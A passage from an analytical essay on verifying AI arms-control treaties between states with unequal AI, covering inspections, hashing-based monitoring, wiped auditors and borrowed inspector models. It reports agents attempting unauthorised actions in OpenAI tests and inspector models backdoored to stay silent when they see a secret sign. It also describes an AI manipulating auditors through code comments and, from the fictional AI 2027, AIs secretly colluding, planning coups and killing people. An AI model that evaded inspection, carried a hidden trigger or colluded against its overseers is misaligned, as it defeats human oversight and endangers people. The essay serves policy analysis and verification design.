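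The gap may affect penalties most of all. A lead in AI could make A richer and better armed, so that B's sanctions hurt less while the gain from cheating grows. If the worst B can do is end the treaty, the penalty is capped. It was also capped in OpenAI's tests, where a disqualified agent could lose at most its credit for the task. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves, so on those tasks an unauthorised attempt was never worse for an agent than giving up. Agents that thought they were already disqualified could lose nothing more, and a state under the heaviest possible sanctions would be in a similar position. Gans and Holden considered giving agents credit for stopping as one remedy, and B could likewise offer to lift some sanctions if A shut down its project.

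The comparison with states fails mainly because penalties work differently. A company that trains an AI agent writes the agent's objective, so it can set the size of the penalty, though the agent may still not respond as intended. B can't write A's objective, and sanctions cost B money. A can also retaliate or leave the treaty. The results on concealment apply better to states, because they build on older economic research into how people and firms avoid detection.

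### Why arms control is rare

States could in principle agree to enough inspection to deter cheating, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016 and ask why rivals don't agree to save the money. They argue that rivals hold back because inspections reveal more than compliance. For example, an inspector who looks for banned weapons at a base also learns how to attack it.

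A deal must therefore be transparent enough that A expects to lose by cheating, and secure enough that B would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack A or build up its own forces. No deal is possible if B needs more access than A can safely give.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, a deal is always possible and never requires perfect monitoring, because A is better off with the agreement than without it. They conclude that this holds even if A could quickly build a decisive weapon. A could give B enough access to learn of a violation almost immediately, which would leave B in no worse a position than without a treaty. But the model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that enough access can always reveal a violation, neither of which is guaranteed with an AI inspector.

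Their historical evidence covers arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 even when it had little to hide, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

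A capability gap changes both how much access the inspecting state needs and how much the inspected state is willing to give. Suppose that B, with a good AI, needs access to 20 of A's sites to deter cheating, and A considers it safe to open 30, so a deal is possible. With a weaker AI, B might need access to 50. A might agree to open more than 30, since a weaker AI would learn less from each visit, but it might not agree to 50.

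Under a mutual agreement, A also inspects B. A's stronger AI would need less access to B's sites to check compliance, but could infer more from whatever it saw. Daley suggests that a capable AI might use bare compliance reports to work out, for example, the pace of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's supply of computing power. A could also store the data and search it again later with better AI. Identical inspection rights would therefore give A both better verification and more intelligence, so B might refuse them even though it needs more access than A does.

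Daley proposes limiting what inspections reveal by using monitoring systems that let the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But Daley adds that nobody knows whether such systems would work against a hostile state.

### Adequate verification

Access burdens the side that grants it, so demanding more detection than deterrence requires can prevent an agreement. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon argue that good verification avoids worst-case planning. Governments find this harder when a technology's consequences are more serious. American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike, and people who work on AI now worry that a superintelligence will go rogue or that an adversary will cross some threshold first. Panda and McKeon also observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect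 the same with AI.

A state with the weaker AI will find worst-case planning especially tempting because it can't list every trick a stronger AI might use. Someone can imagine a way to beat almost any inspection scheme. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how a treaty's opponents can present each hypothetical evasion as proof that the treaty is unverifiable. Technical tests can show how likely inspectors are to detect cheating, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept, as they had to in the test ban talks.

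In 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave the Senate a more practical standard, under which verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheat the benefit. Russia's record suggests that this standard can work even with an unreliable partner. Moscow has repeatedly broken or skirted arms agreements, but the American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits American verification and timely responses with helping to keep it from gaining a clear military advantage.

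That experience may be less reassuring for AI. When each side has thousands of nuclear warheads, a few hidden ones change little, but a single secret AI system might change a great deal. How much it changes depends on the treaty's terms. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden weapon matters less to a rival that already has a hundred. Similarly, if an AI treaty let both sides keep powerful models, a secret one would bring a smaller advantage. If the gain from cheating fell from nine times the penalty to twice the penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 90% to 67%. Panda's advice suits such a treaty better than one under which a single undetected violation could decide the contest.

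## How can the side with the weaker AI close the gap?

A state whose AI is too weak to deter cheating can try to make up for it with wider access, more computing power or someone else's AI. The most obvious remedy is to borrow a better AI from the stronger side, but then the weaker state has to trust an AI supplied by the state it is inspecting.

### More access

The most ambitious proposal for access is Whole-Lab Inspection, from AI Frontiers. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware and read messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they couldn't change anything. AI Frontiers notes that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the evidence already exists. A weaker AI could understand a message in which two engineers discuss a forbidden training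 run.

Finding that message is harder. Suppose a company's staff and AI agents produce a million pages of logs and messages a day, and 100 inspectors read 200 pages each, or 2% of the total. If a violation leaves traces on one page in a thousand, the inspectors will see about 20 of those pages every day. If it leaves traces on only three pages, they have about a 6% chance of seeing any of them. To catch a careful cheat, B needs an AI to choose which pages people read, and a weak AI may choose badly.

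This much access exposes the host's trade secrets. Chinese developers have stayed roughly six to eight months behind despite leaks through spies, hackers and departing employees, so inspectors with a legal right to read everything would probably learn something that spies don't. AI Frontiers argues that these leaks already reveal so much that inspections would change little, but that seems too strong.

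Whole-Lab Inspection also relies on monitoring systems that the inspected company runs, and a government that helped the company cheat could alter them. AI Frontiers expects joint inspections to be enough to secure many years of delay, but nobody has tested them against a state that wanted to cheat.

### More computing power and specialised tools

B can also spend more on its inspector. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and A's eight-month lead comes entirely from better algorithms, B could match A's model by training its own with about 3.3 times as much computation. That is a lot for a whole industry, but B may be able to afford it for a single inspection model.

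A treaty that caps AI training would also limit the models used for inspection. The parties could exempt inspection models, but an AI that excels at finding hidden data centres would also be good at finding hidden missiles, so each side would worry about what else the other did with its exempt model.

Specialised tools need less computation. B could build mock data centres, have its own AI hide forbidden work in them, and train a detector on the results. The privacy experiments with leaked values showed that a model told what to look for can do far better than the same model without instructions. But the detector will learn to catch only the kinds of tricks that B's AI can generate. B could publish the detector and pay outsiders to beat it, which would expose more tricks but also give A a copy to practise on.

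### Third parties and joint inspectorates

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examined who did the inspecting in 31 arms control agreements, which contained 99 verification mechanisms. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspected in 26% and an outside body in 21%. Across all the agreements, these two kinds of body ran only 21% of the mechanisms, but they ran 9 of the 13 that provided for challenge inspections, which follow up a suspected violation.

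Two rivals would therefore probably start by each bringing its own AI, the arrangement that suits B least. Chennery and colleagues recommend bilateral oversight for early AI agreements while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

An inspectorate could run models from several countries on the same evidence and investigate whenever any of them flagged a violation. If their errors were independent, two models that each detect 40% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of lawful conduct would together detect 64% and wrongly flag almost 10%. The real gain in detection would be smaller, because different models often miss the same violations. A neutral body would also struggle to find a strong model of its own, since the leading developers are American and Chinese.

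Institutions can combine evidence that states wouldn't share with each other. B could pass a suspicion to the inspectorate without telling A how it arose, just as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA. For A, though, every additional member of the inspectorate is another possible source of leaks.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under these systems, and any secret successes would be missing from the record. Each system replaced a weaker one. IAEA inspections, for example, first covered research reactors and later every nuclear facility in a state.

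### Why a rival's equipment is hard to trust

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the two looked the same from outside, so American inspectors had to make sure that a container supposedly holding an SS-25 didn't hold an SS-20. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, the neutrons coming through the container formed a different pattern for each missile. The inspectors measured these neutrons with a radiation detector.

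The host fears that such equipment will record secrets, such as details of a warhead's design, and the inspector fears that the host has tampered with it to give false readings. The neutron detector was acceptable partly because a neutron count reveals much less about a warhead than a full gamma-ray spectrum does, and because inspectors could test the detector on a source of known strength.

American inspectors installed an X-ray machine outside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left the plant. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the machine should operate, Soviet officials sent out three missiles without letting the Americans scan them.

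From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on detectors that would measure a secret warhead component but show only a red or green light. No treaty ever used them, for political as well as technical reasons. The two countries never agreed on a chip for the detectors that both could trust, because neither could prove that a chip supplied by the other had no hidden functions.

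Random selection solves this problem for simpler equipment. Suppose A supplies ten identical devices, and B picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If A has rigged one device, there is a 90% chance it is among those nine. But B may take apart a rigged modern chip and still miss the flaw. Researchers have shown that altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors can plant a flaw that ordinary optical inspection won't reveal.

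Another approach is to use a processor designed before anyone would have thought of sabotaging it for warhead inspections. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built a prototype warhead detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II computer. But a capable AI inspector needs chips like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, compared with a few thousand in the 6502.

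Fujimoto and Benz add that experts can check a neutron reading against an objective standard, but no comparable measurement can yet predict whether an AI system will do harm. Distrust of chips already affects ordinary trade. An analysis from Fudan University reports that Chinese concern has grown about tampering and backdoors in the chips the United States is willing to sell.

### The Glass Perimeter

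A 2026 proposal, nicknamed the Glass Perimeter, tries to do without a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that each state will trust only processors that it has made itself. The system would work roughly like this:

1. Data enters and leaves A's data centre through optical fibre. A splitter with no electronics sends a copy of the light to a device that B has built.
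2. B's device computes a hash of the traffic and may send out only that fingerprint. A computes the same hash on its own device and compares the two before the message leaves, so B's device can't send secrets instead.
3. A stores the traffic on site. B later picks some of the hashes at random, and A must take the matching records into a sealed room with no network connection, along with the model and code that produced them.
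4. Computers from each side rerun the work in that room. B's computer may send out only a verdict in an agreed format, which A can read first.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the hashing to all data that enters or leaves a data centre. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya explains that the splitters let each side watch the other's monitoring device, so the only things both sides need to trust are physics and basic cryptography.

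Most of this works equally well whatever the capability gap, because computing and comparing hashes takes no judgement. B's computer does need judgement to decide whether a job served a forbidden purpose. Cankaya considers the use of a permitted model for forbidden work the hardest violation to catch.

The equipment looks affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to copy the traffic inside a data centre would cost 0.2–1.5% of the centre's total cost, or $20–150 million for a $10 billion centre. The target in the system overview is a retrofit that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

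A could build a replica of the system and practise attacking it in private, and a stronger AI would be better at this. However, a real attack would have to get past every layer at once, every time, and a single failure could expose it. A more ordinary problem is honest error. If B checks a million jobs a day and one in a million fails to match because of a hardware fault, B will average one false alarm a day. If B learns to ignore these alarms, A can pass off some of its cheating as faults. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation that reliably determines whether each mismatch came from error or malice.

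In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling any such system trustless, because the parties must still trust the declarations of computing power, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. The Glass Perimeter requires the same trust, and it does not help find undeclared data centres. Still, B's engineers can examine a cable or a locked door far more easily than 80 billion transistors. Cankaya's design is a working draft, and several parts need much more development.

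### AI auditors with wiped memory

Baker and colleagues discuss AI auditors whose memory could be erased after they inspect A's source code, which a human inspector can't forget on request. Like the private AI verification in *AI 2040*, these auditors would report only a short result. Such an auditor could run on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides can physically secure, though engineers haven't built one yet.

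The auditor's report must be too short to carry secrets, and no other signal may leave the room. These limits on outgoing data protect A's weights much better than its ideas. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, while leaking a page of notes on a new training method, at about 20,000 bits, would take 20 seconds.

Both sides also need proof that the auditor's memory is gone. They can fill the machine with random numbers and then read them back, since a machine that returns them all has no room left for anything else. In a first test by Amodo, wiping a rack of AI chips this way took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Shredding the drives may be simpler for a small cluster.

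Wiping also destroys the auditor's reasoning, so if it reports a violation, nobody can ask it to explain. A could keep the evidence under seal while B holds its hash, which would let a second auditor repeat the examination. But A would have to store the evidence securely for years.

A's AI may also try to manipulate the auditor. It could fill the code with comments arguing that a forbidden run falls under an exemption. A will want to study the auditor beforehand to make sure it won't leak secrets, but the more A studies it, the better A can rehearse deceiving it. So B should keep the auditor's weights to itself and let A control what leaves the room, as in the Glass Perimeter.

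### Borrowing an inspector from the stronger side

A could lend B a better model than B can build. If A hands over the weights, B can run the model on its own machines, where A can't see the questions or change the answers. If A keeps the weights and only answers queries, it will learn what B suspects.

Either way, A could train the model to inspect honestly unless it sees a secret sign, such as odd spacing in a log or the name of a particular supplier. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

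Even if the borrowed model has no hidden loyalty, A can test its disguises on its own copy. B can make those tests less reliable by secretly training the borrowed model further.

B's simplest test is to plant violations in sample records and see whether the model reports them. As with reruns, 300 successes out of 300 would make B 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But B would learn nothing about records that carry the secret sign. If the sign is one of a billion possible codes, B will almost certainly never include it in a sample by chance.

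B could try to destroy the sign instead. Its own software could put every record into a standard format, replace names with numbers and reword the text before passing the records to the borrowed model. This would remove many signs in the wording or layout, but also some real clues. A sign in the substance of the evidence, such as a particular pattern of power readings, would survive.

B could also give the same records to models from other makers and investigate any disagreement, or examine how A trained its model. Anthropic's auditing exercises suggest that access to training data can make a planted goal much easier to find, but A could leave out the incriminating data.

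B's best safeguard may be to add the borrowed model's alarms to those of its own inspector, and never to drop a suspicion because the borrowed model finds nothing. If the model points to a building or a line in a log, B can check the claim itself, and a false lead only wastes time. B has no similar way to check an all-clear. Even a disloyal model then can't hide anything that B would otherwise have found, unless it produces so many false leads that B can't investigate any lead properly.

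### Building an inspector together

If A and B built the inspector together, B could see what goes into it. The two sides could agree on the code and training data, B could choose the random numbers that set the starting weights, and each could rerun samples of the training on its own chips. This would make it harder for A to add a hidden loyalty after the design was settled. A could still plant one through training data that looks harmless to B's experts, and the inspector would include only the know-how that A was willing to share.

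*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version. In both endings of this fictional scenario, American and Chinese superintelligences design a shared successor, Consensus-1, to keep the peace between their countries, and both countries replace their existing AI systems with it.

In one ending, neither AI is loyal to its government, and Consensus-1 carries out a bargain between the two AIs and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to its leaders but the Chinese one isn't. The two AIs secretly agree to terms that favour the United States, and China's government later falls in a coup the AIs had planned for years.

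An earlier scene shows why the two governments can't use tests to settle whether China's AI is loyal. American diplomats warn that the AI is probably disloyal and offer tests that an American AI designed. China has older models build and run the tests, which find nothing wrong. The Americans then suggest that the Chinese AI may have sabotaged the tests.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if engineers could reliably make a superintelligence follow a written specification, they could make one shared by two rival countries follow a treaty. Once the shared AI ran most of each country's computers, it would also help find hidden data centres. If one side broke the treaty when the AI ran 30% of its infrastructure, that side would face that 30% as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Kokotajlo and colleagues say nobody can build such an AI today.

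The scenario illustrates a weakness of joint design, though because it is fictional it can't show how likely any of this is. B gains from a joint inspector only if somebody loyal to B understands it, which becomes harder to arrange as the capability gap grows. B may therefore be better served by two separate inspectors, either of which can raise an alarm, than by one they share.

### Why would the leader agree?

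The leader, A, has a reason to help B inspect it. B won't agree to limit its own AI if A's limits might be fake, and without B's agreement, A can't inspect B either. AI Frontiers points out that dangerous AI could destabilise the whole world wherever it was developed, so even A has an interest in knowing what B is doing.

Suppose a working agreement is worth 10 to A, but B won't sign unless A helps it inspect, and A values the secrets it would lose by helping at 3. A then gains 7 by helping. But if A expects to win an open race and values that prospect at 12, it will refuse. A leader therefore has the strongest motive to be verifiable when it fears the race itself, or fears that B will sabotage its projects because B can't tell restraint from well-hidden cheating.

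Some American companies say they want limits that others can check. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic's support for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also favours coordination to slow future development. Neither company has begun a formal pause. Support for verification in principle may also weaken once inspections become likely. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at almost any site on short notice. When the Soviet Union showed it was willing to accept them in 1987, the United States backed away, partly because its agencies and contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

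The leading state will probably prefer remedies that reveal little beyond its compliance, such as proofs that B's simple checker can verify, or the Glass Perimeter. Lending B its best model is riskier, because B could use it for many things besides inspection.

### Parity as a treaty term

A treaty could also try to remove the gap. The AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040* would make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. AIs from other companies and countries would watch what each AI did. China would have an extra reason to accept, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. Under such a treaty, B could inspect A using a model as good as any that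 A may lawfully have.

Equal obligations don't produce parity by themselves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would prohibit superintelligence for every party, and its preamble states that the treaty's stability depends on verifying that all of them comply. But if state B is eight months behind state A when both stop, it stays behind. To close the gap, the treaty must slow A down or speed B up. If B kept its normal pace, it would catch up in eight months if A stopped completely and in 16 if A continued at half speed. It would probably take longer in practice, because followers learn a lot from the leader's progress and A would be making less of it.

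The strongest objection is that dangerous capability would spread. Suppose each developer with a frontier model has a 1% chance a year of losing it to thieves or letting someone misuse it disastrously. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 2% with two developers and 26% with 30. Shared monitoring might lower each developer's risk, but it would have to do so about fifteenfold to offset the larger number of developers. Published research would also reach states and groups outside the treaty.

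Some people object to equality with particular governments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, which could use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale or to change the balance of power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the concern about repression doesn't depend on it. A state with an eight-month lead can also delay a risky model for a few months without falling behind, which a state level with its rival can't do.

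Equal AI might not keep the two states equal for long, either. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's. The plan therefore extends monitoring to economic growth as well as data centres, which gives inspectors more to check.

Parity is also hard to verify. A could release a model at the agreed ceiling and keep a better one secret. B would need effective inspections to find it, but those inspections would themselves depend on parity.

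A narrower term would require A to share only its inspection tools, which would spread less capability than opening up all research. But an AI that can read deliberately misleading code and spot disguised buildings would also help its owner break into computers and choose military targets.
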